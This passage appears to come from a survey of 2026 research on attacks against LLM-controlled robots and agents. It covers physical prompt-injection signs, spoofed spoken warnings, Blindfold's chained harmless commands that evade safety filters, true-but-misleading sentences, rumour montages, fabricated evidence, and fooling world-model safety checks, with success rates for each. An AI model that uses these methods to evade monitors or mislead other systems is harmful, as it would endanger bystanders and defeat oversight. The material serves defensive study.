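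Burbano and colleagues also designed signs for single pictures, to compare them with signs designed for many pictures at once. In the landing test, the single-picture signs succeeded 84% of the time on the pictures they were made for, but only 48% of the time on new ones. Signs designed for many pictures succeeded on 71% of new pictures. An attacker who knows the exact camera view can do better with a tailored sign, but is unlikely to know that view when a drone is descending through wind.

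### How often the signs worked

CHAI was tested on four systems. The first was a drone that had to choose between landing on an empty roof and a crowded one, which had the attacker's sign on it. DriveLM, a driving system, chose actions based on photographs of real streets. CloudTrack, which finds objects from the air, searched for a police car while the attacker's sign was on a civilian car. The fourth was a small robotic car in a university corridor, with printed signs either on another vehicle or nearby.

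Each system ran with two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller open model InternVL2.5 8B. The table gives the share of pictures for which the model produced the attacker's chosen answer. The pictures in the first three rows were not used to design the signs.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
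| Aerial tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robotic car, sign on another vehicle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, sign nearby | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

In the driving test, InternVL gave the attacker's chosen answer a third of the time without an attack (the "no sign" columns), so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o rarely gave that answer without a sign, so the signs caused almost all of its errors. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's better reading. If they are right, a more capable model can be easier to hijack because it reads the attacker's sign more reliably.

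Other accounts of CHAI give different figures. *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, a February 2026 news report from UC Santa Cruz, gives 95.5% for aerial tracking, 81.8% for driving and 68.1% for landing. The introduction to the latest version of the paper gives the same numbers, but its results table gives 92.5% for tracking, 81.8% for driving and 72.8% for landing on the pictures used to design the signs. These differences are small compared with the effect of the signs, and the table's figures are the ones to use.

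GPT-4o's explanations show how the signs worked on the robotic car. The model detected the sign and the obstacles and correctly identified the risk of a collision if the car moved forward, but it still instructed the car to move forward because the sign suggested that this was safe. In another test, CHAI's sign also overrode a real stop sign.

Some of the signs contain no command. The landing sign describes a roof as safe, and the tracking sign labels an ordinary car as a police car. A model trained to ignore orders from strangers could still treat these statements as true, along with the false address on the board beside the gate. In simulation, the drone landed on the clear roof in every run without a sign. With the sign, it landed on the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs. The stated reason was that the clear roof looked empty but had no explicit indication that it was safe.

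Burbano and colleagues don't know why some colours work better than others. According to UC Santa Cruz, their experiments showed that wording matters more than appearance, but appearance can still decide whether an attack succeeds. The signs also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, which could make them harder for bystanders to recognise.

The models in these tests are old by current standards, and neither had special training for driving or flying. Later work suggests that the weakness persists in newer models. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports success rates of 70% to 98% in simulation for an attacker who can't see the user's requests, a harder condition than CHAI's. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested 12 models on wearable devices. Claude and GPT models were generally harder to mislead but still vulnerable in several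 tasks, while Qwen3-VL-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were more vulnerable despite their size. Across the models, injected text had more influence on tasks that involved decisions or judgements about safety.

An operator could stop these attacks by preventing the vehicle from reading, but then it couldn't read a road worker's sign. Accepting instructions only from known people can work for a smart speaker in a private home, but not for a car on a public street or a drone in a disaster zone. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the machine must decide whether an instruction is appropriate to its mission and surroundings. This is demanding, because in the corridor test a model identified the relevant danger and still made the wrong decision.

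### False alarms that stop a robot

A robot that hears someone shout a warning should usually stop. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) examines an attacker who exploits this by playing short, plausible safety warnings near a robot's microphone. This is an attack on availability, because the attacker wants the robot to stop working rather than do anything dangerous.

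The experiment simulated a household robot's decisions and used no physical robot. At each decision, the model received a generated picture of a room, the robot's current task, the conversation so far and a transcript of what the microphone had picked up. The model then chose one of about 25 actions, such as picking something up, calling a person or stopping. The four models were Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B. The experimenters used ordinary phrases of a few words as warnings and didn't tune them to any model.

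With no defence, the five most effective phrases stopped the robot in 68% of trials, averaged over the models. Across all 15 phrases, the rate was between about 10% and 40%, depending on the model. Direct orders to stop worked better than most reports of danger. Reports that the model could check against the camera image, such as a spill on the floor, rarely worked. A report of an overheating motor worked more often because the model could not disprove it from the image.

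Three different warnings stopped Gemini in 98% of trials and InternVL in 79%, compared with 74% and 38% for a single warning. Repeating the same warning three times made the attack slightly more effective against Gemini but less effective against InternVL and Qwen. Steinberg and Gal think that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of one emergency. That is normally good safety practice, but it fails when all the warnings come from the same loudspeaker. The buyers of NEI Webworld shares made a similar mistake when they took hundreds of messages from three people for the views of many.

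The weakness seems to come from a general readiness to follow instructions. Safety training is not the main cause, at least in Qwen. Steinberg and Gal tested a version of the model that other developers had altered to remove its learned tendency to refuse harmful requests. It stopped in 14.5% of attacks, compared with 13.8% for the original.

They then compared six defensive versions of the robot's standing instructions with an undefended baseline, which they count as a seventh defence. The table shows results for the five most effective phrases, averaged over the four models. "Any disruption" also counts cases in which the robot called a person or merely acknowledged the warning instead of doing its task.

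| Standing instruction | Robot stopped | Any disruption |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 68% | 72% |
| Act only on a registered voice | 58% | 70% |
| Check the warning against the camera | 31% | 50% |
| Slow down and alert someone, but don't stop on sound alone | 24% | 53% |
| Reason through four checks before stopping | 22% | 42% |
| Ignore warnings from the microphone | 12% | 41% |
| Wait for three consistent signals within a few seconds | 9% | 41% |

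The voice rule barely helped because the model receives only a transcript, which doesn't show who spoke. Checking against the camera lowered the average stop rate but raised InternVL's from 45% to 71%. Waiting for three signals gave the lowest stop rate, but an attacker can play three warnings as easily as one, and the machine might not stop for someone who has a hand caught in it and shouts only once.

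The right-hand column needs some caution because Qwen often acknowledged messages instead of working even when there was no attack, so some of the disruption is its normal behaviour. Calling a person also counts as disruption, although one of the defences tells the robot to do that. Even so, Qwen's results show how a defence can hide a problem. Under the instruction to ignore warnings, it stopped in only 10% of attacks, but in another 88%, instead of working, it acknowledged the warning and explained that it wouldn't act on it.

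The instruction to ignore warnings caused a more serious problem, because all four models then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. Steinberg and Gal report that, in their tests, every prompt that reduced the attack's success also reduced the response to genuine hazards.

This trade-off is to be expected, because the model can't tell a true warning from a false one when both produce the same transcript and the picture doesn't settle the matter. Better wording in the prompt can change how often the robot stops, but the missing evidence has to come from another source, such as a temperature sensor in the motor or software that identifies the speaker before transcription. Steinberg and Gal recommend changes of this kind but didn't test them.

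One of their comparisons suggests that separating channels helps. When the operator's orders also arrived through the microphone, the attacker's warnings stopped the robot in 5% to 14% of trials, averaged over all phrases and defences. When the operator used a separate text channel, the figure was 2% to 4%, although the warnings still reached the model.

### Harmless steps with a harmful result

A robot can also cause harm by following a series of commands that each look innocent. For example, "pick up the cup", "move to the desk" and "turn your wrist" can together make it pour water over a keyboard. In *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built Blindfold, an automated attack that exploits this difference between the wording of commands and their physical effect.

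Blindfold is a form of jailbreaking rather than indirect prompt injection, because the attacker is someone who can give the robot orders, such as a visitor to a shopping centre. The attacker asks only for movements and never makes the harmful request, even in disguise.

The system prepares the commands on the attacker's own computer. A language model with its safeguards disabled breaks the harmful goal into basic robot actions. Next, the system finds the action that contributes most to the harm and surrounds it with harmless ones, so that the sequence resembles an ordinary chore. A conventional program then checks whether the robot could carry out each step, for example whether its gripper is empty before it picks something up. If a step is impossible, the planning model revises the sequence.

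Huang and colleagues tested Blindfold in a household simulator with 187 harmful instructions and eight models, each with an added safeguard that checked the language of its inputs and outputs. On every model, more than 80% of the attacks got past the safeguard. In a test with GPT-4o, direct harmful requests got through 27% of the time and Blindfold's commands 93% of the time. About 78% of the Blindfold commands that got through produced the intended physical result, so roughly 72% of all Blindfold attempts succeeded, compared with about 7% of direct requests.

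Without the method's covering actions, only 60% of the commands got past GPT-4o's safeguards, apparently because the model could still infer the purpose from the sequence. Without the program that checked each step, nearly as many got through, but only 42% of those led to the intended result. More capable models also tended to carry out the attacker's plan more reliably once the attack got through, the reverse of the "security by incompetence" that limited attacks in WASP.

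On a real robot arm controlled by GPT-4o, 18 of 20 attacks got past the safeguards and 12 produced the intended action. The experimenters replaced people and dangerous substances with safe objects, such as a toy and plain water, but described them to the model as the real thing. They also gave the model the objects' coordinates, so the test provides little evidence about whether the attacks would still work if the robot's vision made errors.

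Filters designed for chatbots helped little. In the simulator, Llama Guard, which screens a model's inputs and outputs, reduced the share of attacks that got through GPT-4o from 93% to 86%. VeriSafe, which checks proposed actions against formal safety rules, did better but still let through 76.5%. The real arm had its built-in safe mode on, which limits speed, acceleration and joint angles. In one test it still moved to the toy standing in for a person and gripped the toy's hair, which a robot can do slowly and within all of those limits.

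## How can true statements lead an LLM to a false conclusion?

Blindfold's commands were harmful only in sequence. Similarly, several true statements can together suggest something false. The neighbour who told the delivery company that the customer at number 12 had moved house could have tried to mislead it without lying. Suppose a removal van stopped outside number 12 this morning to deliver a sofa, and the customer often talks about moving to the coast. The neighbour tells the company's message line only that the van stopped there and that the customer talks about moving. If the drone's model concludes that the customer has moved, it will be wrong even though everything it read was true.

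Fact-checking the messages wouldn't help, because both would pass. The mistake lies in the step from the facts to the conclusion.

### Warrants, undercutters and paltering

The facts behind an argument are its grounds. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin used the word "warrant" for the link that lets such facts support a claim. People usually leave warrants unstated. If the drone's camera shows a "12" on a gate and the model concludes that the customer lives there, the warrant is that the number on a gate identifies the house behind it.

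Someone who disagrees can offer a rebuttal, which is an opposing claim such as "the customer lives at number 14". They can also offer an undercutter, the philosopher John Pollock's term for a statement that weakens the warrant without asserting the opposite conclusion. One example is "the council renumbered part of this street last year", which makes numbers on gates less reliable without indicating where the customer lives.

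A true undercutter may still deserve little weight. If the drone's notes record three successful deliveries to this gate since the renumbering, the renumbering is irrelevant to this parcel. An attacker who uses an undercutter hopes the model will give it too much weight.

Paltering means misleading someone by saying true things, as the neighbour did with the van and the coast. *JANUS* (2026), a study of how LLMs distort facts when they communicate with people, draws on research into several of the many ways to palter. A speaker can emphasise some facts over others, describe the same facts in different but equivalent words, or change the order of the arguments or the precision of the numbers.

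An LLM can palter, misleading people with true statements. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) tested an LLM instructed to argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate claims. The model declined 14.8% of the time. When it did argue, it still had 64% of the persuasive effect of a model without the restriction.

### A true note about the wrong danger

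Paltering can also mislead an LLM, and one sentence may be enough. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the model GPT-5.6 Luna reviewed a function that displays a log file on a web page. The function had a security flaw, because text in the log could contain code that a visitor's browser would run. Luna correctly classified the function as vulnerable, with a confidence of 0.93.

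The experimenters then added a note, presented as an analyst's comment, saying that the function never writes past the end of a certain block of memory. This was true but concerned a different kind of flaw. Luna now called the function safe, with a confidence of 0.98, although the code hadn't changed and the note didn't state whether the function was safe.

Hu and colleagues call this the one-relation attack, because it targets a single link between evidence and conclusion. The attacker can add one sentence to the evidence but can't alter the original material or look inside the victim model. The attacker does know the question, the evidence and the correct answer. The attack has five stages:

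1. An attacking model reconstructs the warrants that connect the evidence to the answer.
2. It chooses a warrant that matters to the answer and that the evidence gives some reason to doubt.
3. It writes up to ten sentences that weaken this warrant without stating a conclusion.
4. A simple program flags any sentence containing names, numbers or code terms that don't appear in the evidence.
5. The attacker releases one sentence.

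The last stage has two versions. With feedback, the attacker tries the sentences on the victim one at a time and releases the first that produces a wrong answer. Without feedback, the attacking model selects the sentence it predicts will work best.

This process doesn't guarantee that the sentence is true. In the version with feedback, the attacker can even use a sentence that the program has flagged. Luna later checked the sentences that had succeeded against it and found that the evidence didn't support 11.9% of the medical ones and 4.2% of those about code. This check was not independent, because Luna had also written the sentences.

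The experiment used eighteen victim models and 1,000 inputs in each of two domains, medicine and code. The medical inputs came from PubMedQA, a set of research questions that a model answers "yes", "no" or "maybe" after reading a study's abstract. The code inputs were functions from real software, taken from PrimeVul, and half of them were vulnerable. The added sentence appeared as part of the abstract in the medical tests and as an analyst's note in the code tests.

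### When one sentence can reverse an answer

Hu and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to explain how one sentence could be enough. Suppose that an LLM gives each possible answer a score and chooses the highest. The correct answer starts with a lead over its rival, called the margin. For a chosen warrant, the reversal condition is

C = (feasible weakening × differential contribution) / margin

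The differential contribution is how much the warrant adds to the correct answer's lead over the rival. The feasible weakening is the largest fraction of the warrant's strength that a true sentence can remove. If C is greater than 1, some true sentence can put the rival ahead, but if C is less than 1, no sentence that weakens only this warrant can.

Suppose the warrant contributes 0.9 and the margin is 0.4. The contribution can exceed the margin because other evidence may favour the rival. If a sentence can weaken the warrant by 0.6, it removes 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 from the lead. C is then 0.54 / 0.4 = 1.35, and the rival finishes 0.14 ahead. If a sentence can weaken the warrant by at most 0.4, it removes at most 0.36. C is then 0.9, and the correct answer keeps a lead of at least 0.04.

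A close decision is therefore easier to reverse than a clear one. The attacker also needs a warrant that is important and open to doubt, so they search for one in the second stage of the attack.

The calculation assumes that the contributions of different warrants add up, and that the sentence weakens only one warrant. Both assumptions may be false for a real LLM. A sentence about a study's small sample, for instance, could weaken several inferences at once. Hu and colleagues didn't measure contributions or margins inside the victim models, and the attack relies on rough substitutes for them. The condition explains how a reversal could happen, but it can't predict which real answers will change.

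They also derive limits for models in which the effect isn't linear. In the example, suppose the rate at which weakening reduces the lead can change by up to 1 over the full range. A weakening of 0.6 would then remove between 0.36 and 0.72. The margin of 0.4 lies between those values, so the calculation no longer shows whether the answer changes.

Another extension covers attacks on several warrants at once. If two warrants have C values of 0.7 and 0.5 against the same rival, fully weakening only one of them does not reverse the answer. An attacker who can fully weaken both at once can reverse it, because their combined value is 1.2.

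### How often the answers changed

The attack success rate counts only inputs that a victim answered correctly before the attack. With feedback and up to ten sentences, the rate averaged 54.9% for the eight proprietary models and 80.0% for the ten open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The table lists results for the two domains separately and shows how often the first of the ten sentences worked.

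| Inputs and models | Correct before the attack | Changed by the first sentence | Changed by any of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, proprietary | 71.4% | 18.6% | 57.8% |
| Medical, open-weight | 64.9% | 25.8% | 66.8% |
| Code, proprietary | 64.0% | 24.1% | 51.9% |
| Code, open-weight | 54.4% | 60.4% | 93.1% |

The best-of-ten figures describe an attacker who can test sentences on the victim before choosing one. The chance that a single sentence would work was lower, about one in five for proprietary models. Some of the victims also ran with settings that make their answers vary, so over ten attempts a model could change its answer for reasons unrelated to the added sentences. Asking the original question ten times would show how much this matters, but the study's controls don't include that test.

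An attacker without feedback has only one chance. Across the ten models for which Hu and colleagues list results without feedback, success rates ranged from 27% to 57% on medical questions and from 21% to 83% on code. GPT-5.6 Terra was the most resistant in both domains. The attacking model seems fairly good at judging its own sentences. The sentences it chose changed 28% of Qwen2.5-32B's medical answers, compared with 16% for the first sentence in the version with feedback. However, the two versions used separately written sets of sentences, which may explain part of the difference.

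Two controls tested whether the attack works for the reason given. Luna attacked itself on 100 inputs in each domain, with three sentences per input. In one control the sentences weakened an unimportant warrant, and in the other they neutrally restated a detail from the evidence. On medical questions, at least one of the three sentences succeeded in 55% of cases for the real attack, 27% for the unimportant warrant and 11% for the neutral restatement. This is good evidence that the choice of warrant affects whether the attack succeeds.

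The evidence from code is weaker. The corresponding rates were 37%, 21% and 28%, and the difference between the real attack and the neutral restatement could easily be due to chance (p = 0.136). Individually, the attack's sentences succeeded 20% of the time and the neutral ones 17%. Much of the effect on code may come just from drawing Luna's attention to a detail.

Models trained to reason at length were more vulnerable than ordinary models on medical questions, but not consistently on code. On medical questions, the three DeepSeek-R1 models changed their answers more often than Qwen2.5 models of the same size, by 21 to 28 percentage points. Two reasoning versions of Microsoft's Phi-4 models were 22 and 5 points more vulnerable than the ordinary versions. On code, the DeepSeek models were more vulnerable by less than 10 points, while the Phi reasoning models were about 8 and 9 points less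 vulnerable than their ordinary versions. The models in each pair also differ in other parts of their training, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

Some models also reported very high confidence in their wrong answers. Every medical error the study counted for Luna had a reported confidence of at least 0.8, so a rule that accepts only answers at or above that level would have accepted them all. The medical figures somewhat overstate confidence in wrong answers, because they use the most confident wrong answer from up to ten attempts.

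### Debate among three models

Having several models discuss a question is a common way to catch mistakes. Hu and colleagues tested it with a team of Luna, DeepSeek-R1-14B and Phi-4. They chose cases that all three models had answered correctly before the attack and in which the added sentence had changed Luna's answer. Each model read the evidence with the sentence included and answered alone. It then saw all three answers with their reasons and could revise its own once. The majority decided the team's answer.

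Debate raised the team error rate from 50.0% to 59.5%. The experimenters set the starting rate by selecting 232 teams that began with the right answer and 232 that began with the wrong one. After the debate, 55 of the correct teams had become wrong and only 11 of the wrong teams had become correct. If these rates held elsewhere, debate would increase errors whenever fewer than five in six teams started out wrong.

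The selection made recovery harder in the code cases because all three members of every wrong team had given the wrong answer, leaving none to argue for the right one. The medical teams weren't selected this way, yet 40 of them went from right to wrong and only 8 from wrong to right.

A likely explanation is that the models exchanged opinions but had no new evidence. They had all read the same misleading sentence, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. The experiment doesn't show that the discussion caused the harm, because it has no comparison in which the models reconsider without seeing each other's answers.

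### Lucky guesses and reasonable changes

The highest success rate, 93.1% for open-weight models on code, is also the hardest to interpret. Half of the functions were vulnerable, so a model could score about 50% by guessing, and these models averaged only 54.4% before the attack. If a model either knew the answer or guessed between two equally likely options, an accuracy of 54.4% would mean that it knew about 9% of the answers and guessed the rest. More than four-fifths of its correct answers would be guesses.

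Qwen2.5-7B labelled almost every function safe. It was right about 471 of the 500 safe functions but recognised only 31 of the 500 vulnerable ones. The attack changed 92% of its correct answers, but most of those answers reflected this bias towards "safe" and little understanding of the code.

The proprietary models provide better evidence because they could tell safe functions from vulnerable ones to some extent. Luna recognised 279 of the vulnerable functions, and for 73.5% of those, at least one of ten sentences made it call the function safe. For Terra, the figure was 48.5% of 293. Hiding a flaw that a reviewer has already found is the more dangerous kind of error.

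Noisy labels may also produce false successes. The experiment treats the benchmark's label as the correct answer. If the label is wrong and the added sentence leads a model to the right answer, the attack still counts as a success. This is a particular concern for medical questions, where the line between "yes" and "maybe" is often a matter of judgement. Even the best model agreed with the medical labels only 77.7% of the time, and readers can't tell from the success rates how many of the disagreements come from bad labels.

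Some changed answers may also have been reasonable. A medical sentence might be a reminder that a study was small or found only a correlation. A careful reader could move from "yes" to "maybe" after reading it, but the experiment counts this as an error, just like a move from "yes" to "no".

Hu and colleagues answer this in their theory by arguing that an added sentence provides no new information if the original evidence already implies it, so the correct answer can't change. The argument holds for a reader who has already noticed everything that follows from the evidence. It also requires strict implication, whereas Luna's check accepted any reasonable interpretation of the evidence.

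Readers can also infer more from an analyst's note than it states. If a reviewer comments only on a function's use of memory, a colleague may reasonably infer that memory was the main concern. People rely on such inferences, which are usually right because most reviewers mention what matters. Doctors and programmers would have to judge a sample of the changed answers without knowing the labels to find out how many were real mistakes. Until then, the medical results without feedback are probably the best guide to the attack's strength, although they too depend on the labels.

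### True posts arranged to suggest a rumour

While the one-relation attack weakens a link that the evidence supports, Generative Montage is more like the neighbour's use of the removal van, in that it leads a model to supply a link that the evidence lacks. *Lying with Truths* introduced the method in January 2026. In November, a larger study by Hu, He and colleagues (2026), *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, applied it to 1,090 rumours and 14 models.

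The name comes from film editing. In the Kuleshov effect, viewers see different emotions in the same neutral face depending on the images around it. Generative Montage applies this idea to a feed of social media posts, using three roles that GPT-4.1-mini plays in turn:

- The Writer selects true reports about an event and combines them into a story that makes the rumour plausible without presenting it as fact.
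- The Editor divides the story into short posts and arranges them, placing related details together and clarifying ones late.
- The Director checks the posts against the original reports, scores how strongly they seem to support the rumour, and sends back criticism for up to five rounds at each stage.

The posts then appear under several fake identities in a simulated feed. The victim model reads the feed and reports its conclusions before receiving the rumour, then judges whether the feed supports the rumour. Each model does this five times for each rumour.

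The rumours came from Twitter posts about six events, including the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. One rumour held that Ahmed Merabet, a police officer, was the first person killed. The posts placed him near the start of the attack and later reported his death, but did not give the order of the deaths. A model combined these facts and accepted that he was the first victim, having reported a confidence of 0.92 in its earlier reading of the feed. All five runs accepted the rumour.

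Acceptance was above 65% in 12 of the 14 models. It averaged 74.4% for proprietary models and 70.3% for open-weight ones. The exceptions were Qwen2.5-3B, at 55.4%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, at 42.4%. Two older Claude Haiku models accepted 91.5% and 76.7%, so resistance improved from one generation to the next. Larger versions of GPT-4.1 were also more resistant than smaller ones, but larger versions of Qwen2.5 were less resistant. All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the figures are weak evidence about the strongest current ones.

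Hu and colleagues tested the method on the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours with parts removed to see what they contributed. Acceptance fell from 77.0% with the full method to 69.7% without the Editor's arrangement and to 63.5% without the Director's criticism. It was 26.8% when a single model did everything from one prompt. The simpler versions also made fewer calls to the model, so part of the full method's advantage may come from the extra calls rather than the division into roles.

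Asking the victim to reason step by step raised acceptance by 3 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by 7 for DeepSeek-R1-7B. Combining several opinions was also a weak safeguard. A majority vote of the five runs accepted between 60% and 75% of the rumours, depending on the model family. A separate judge, which saw the feed and all five reports, accepted between 58% and 70%. As in the debate experiment, every opinion rested on the same evidence.

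### Did the posts cause the false beliefs?

The events took place in 2014 and 2015, so the rumours may have been in the models' training data. A test of three small models on 158 of the rumours suggests that this had little effect on whether models accepted them. The three models answered "true" in 57%, 60% and 89% of trials when given the posts, and in 0.4%, 0% and 5.5% when given the same instructions without the posts.

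However, acceptance depended heavily on the particular posts. When the experimenters replaced the real names in the source reports with invented ones and had the system write new posts, acceptance fell by 20 to 25 points. Swapping the names in otherwise identical posts made almost no difference, so the fall came mainly from the new writing. A success rate from one batch of posts may therefore be a poor guide to the next.

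Single posts also had less effect outside the story built around them. In a separate test on six models, the experimenters identified the post that, shown alone, most increased each model's belief in a rumour. Removing that post from the full feed changed the verdict from "true" to "false" in 15.5% of feeds, compared with 4.8% for removing a random post. Adding it to ordinary reports about the event had no consistent effect on belief.

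Accepting a rumour isn't always a mistake, because the rumours include claims that the original dataset had marked as unverified, and some of those may be true. In the example from the 2015 Germanwings crash, the rumour was that the aircraft disappeared from radar at 9:39 UTC. The posts reported the loss of the radar signal and gave the time 9:39 UTC, and most readers would reasonably connect the two. A classifier built for Grounded Monitor, a defence proposed in the same study, flagged 6.3% of the rumour feeds as containing a post that would establish the rumour outright if accurate.

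The wording of the test probably raised acceptance too. The models had to judge whether the feed supported the rumour, and they could answer only "true" or "false". Evidence can support a claim without proving it, but the test had no option for inconclusive support. The acceptance rate therefore includes both firm false beliefs and weaker judgements that the rumour fitted the posts.

### When the evidence is fabricated

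Inventing evidence is the more familiar way to mislead a model. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested it in *The Facade of Truth* with a system called MISBELIEF. The model may draw a sensible inference from such evidence, but the evidence itself is false. A complete check of the sources could expose this deception, whereas the neighbour's two messages would pass that check.

MISBELIEF uses GPT-4.1 to turn real news articles into false claims of three levels of difficulty. The easy claims contradict known facts, while the hard ones stay close to the article but change its meaning by shifting the logic or omitting context. GPT-4.1 then produces supporting evidence in three roles. A Planner invents the evidence, such as expert statements or leaked reports, a Reviewer looks for conflicts with well-known facts, and a Refiner rewrites the evidence to remove them. This produced 4,800 false claims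 in eight subject areas, each with several pieces of invented evidence.

Seven models, counting Qwen-Turbo with and without reasoning as two, then rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). The ratings rose by an average of 93.0% when the evidence was present. That percentage makes the change sound larger than it is, because the scale starts at 1. For the hard claims, GPT-5's average rating rose from 1.94 to 3.91, about half the length of the scale but enough to move the model from disbelief to belief.

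The Planner's first drafts slightly lowered GPT-5's rating of the hard claims, to 1.72, but one round of review and rewriting raised it to 3.57. Crude fabrications can make a model less likely to accept a claim, so a test that uses only crude ones will make the model look safer than it is.

Qwen-Turbo provides a cleaner test of reasoning's effect than the one-relation experiment, because the same model was tested with and without reasoning. When the model saw no evidence, reasoning made little difference to its rating of the hard claims (2.03 with reasoning, 2.09 without). When it saw the refined evidence, the rating was 4.05 with reasoning and 3.36 without. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning led the model to build on the evidence when it should have questioned it. This agrees with the medical results for the one-relation attack, but it comes from only one model.

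The false beliefs also affected the models' advice. Wan and colleagues asked them 800 practical questions, such as whether to get vaccinated, with and without the invented evidence. GPT-5's recommendation changed in 29% of cases and Qwen2.5-72B's in 37.6%. Cautious advice, such as waiting for confirmation, often changed to riskier advice.

The models may not have been reasoning badly. Human experts judged 89.5% of the invented evidence they examined to be credible. A person who read a convincing expert statement and had no way to check it might also believe the claim.

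## What happens when an attacker makes an agent mispredict the results of its actions?

Besides inventing evidence about what has already happened, an attacker can mislead an agent about what its next action will do, so that it takes a harmful action it predicts will be harmless. The clearest case is an attack on an agent that checks its actions with a separate world model, a simulator trained to predict their results.

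### Checking an action before taking it

A programming agent often works through a terminal, a text window in which it types commands and reads the computer's replies. With a world model, each command goes through three steps:

1. The agent proposes a command.
2. The world model predicts what the terminal would show if the command ran.
3. The agent, or a program supervising it, reads the prediction and either runs the command or asks for another.

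Nothing changes on the real computer until the command runs. Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026), in *False Prophets*, write the prediction as

ô₍t+1₎ = M(o₁, …, oₜ; a₁, …, aₜ)

Here M is the world model, each o is an observation, each a is an action, and the hat on ô marks a prediction. The agent is considering the last action, aₜ. To look further ahead, it adds the predicted observation to the history as though it had happened, then predicts the result of the next action. An early mistake therefore affects every later prediction.

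An observation can also leave out much of what an action does. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which changes the computer but may produce no informative output. A world model could predict the screen perfectly and still give no warning that an action will delete an important file.

The Qwen Team introduced one of the main simulators of this kind in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026). It learned from more than 10 million recorded interactions and covers seven kinds of environment, including terminals, web pages and Android phones. Its developers mainly use it to train agents, but its predictions of what an action will do could also serve as a safety check.

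Other researchers have built such checks from LLMs. *SeerGuard* (2026) predicts a phone's next screen before an agent taps anything. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM to predict an action's immediate and long-term consequences and compare them with written safety rules. On the WASP tasks, it raised the share of runs that followed the rules from 54.8% to 97.6%. HarmonyGuard, which checks actions without predicting their consequences, reached 92.9%, so most of the improvement didn't require prediction. The WASP attacks also target the agent, so these results don't show how well the predictor would work if an attacker tried to fool it.

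### A clean-up that deletes system files

Imgrund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a script that deletes leftover files after a program is built. The script finds the project's folder by reading an environment variable, a named setting that programs can look up. GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software automatically, normally provides this variable. The world model predicts a routine clean-up on the assumption that the variable exists, and the agent runs the script.

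On the agent's real machine, nobody has set the variable. The terminal treats a missing variable as empty text, so the folder's address loses its first part. The shortened address points to a system folder that contains some of the computer's basic programs, and the script deletes that folder's contents.

The script contains no false statement or hidden instruction. The world model's prediction would have been correct on a GitHub server, but the agent was using a different kind of machine. Nothing in the history revealed the difference, so the formula gave the model no way to detect it. The same error could happen without an attacker, but an attacker can look for such differences and write scripts that depend on them.

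### What an attacker could gain

The threat model in *False Prophets* assumes that the attacker can influence the agent's input and get commands to the world model. The paper examines what happens after the commands arrive and does not specify a delivery method, though prompt injection is one possibility.

An attack on integrity hides a harmful command in a script that looks harmless when simulated. For example, the command might run only if a program's version differs from the one the world model expects. An attack on availability uses a program that runs far longer than predicted and ties up the real computer. The attacker can also make the world model generate an enormous output. The operator pays for those tokens twice, first when the world model generates them and then when the agent reads them.

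The world model needs the full session history, which puts secrets at risk. If the agent displays a temporary key and then deletes it from the computer, the key remains in the world model's input. An attacker who can't see the world model's output might still extract the key by manipulating the agent, or infer something about it from whether the agent runs a particular command.

Imgrund and colleagues chose not to publish a complete attack, and they know of no publicly available agent system that relies on a world model. Their experiment measures how often predictions fail, which is only one part of a complete attack.

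### How often the predictions failed

The benchmark, AgentWorld-Robust, has 700 short terminal scripts, 100 for each of seven possible causes of error. The experimenters had a free language model write the scripts, to represent an attacker with few resources. They tested a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's 32-billion-parameter Code World Model (CWM).

Each model had to predict a script's exit code, a number that shows whether a program ended normally, and what the script would print within 30 seconds. The experimenters then ran the scripts in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the scripts could do no damage. The table gives the percentage of wrong predictions.

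| What the scripts test | Qwen, output | CWM, output | Qwen, exit code | CWM, exit code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running time and memory | 52% | 69% | 28% | 44% |
| Randomness and timing | 69% | 91% | 6% | 8% |
| Missing knowledge of software | 59% | 91% | 5% | 15% |
| Outside devices and networks | 95% | 89% | 13% | 7% |
| Very long outputs | 75% | 84% | 13% | 74% |
| Misleading code | 9% | 69% | 0% | 10% |
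| Prompt injection | 4% | 45% | 0% | 1% |
| All scripts | 52% | 77% | 9% | 23% |

The paper's headline figure, a 95% success rate for attackers, is Qwen's error rate on the output of scripts that depend on outside devices and networks. The abstract describes these as mispredictions "in agentic pipelines", but the experiment tested the world models alone, with no agent deciding whether to act. The scoring also required an exact match, so a prediction of the current time that was one second off would count as an error, just as a failure to predict the loss of a system folder would.

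The scoring could also be too lenient. A successful deletion usually prints nothing, so a model could predict both the output and the exit code correctly while being wrong about which files would be deleted. The error rates are therefore a poor guide to how many dangerous commands an agent would approve.

The exit-code results are more worrying, because both models were much less accurate when something went wrong, which is when a safety check is needed most. Of the 700 scripts, 612 ended normally, so a program that always predicted success would have been right 87% of the time. Qwen was right 91% of the time and CWM 77%. Of the 75 scripts that ran out of time or memory, Qwen predicted the correct exit code for 49% and CWM for 1%.

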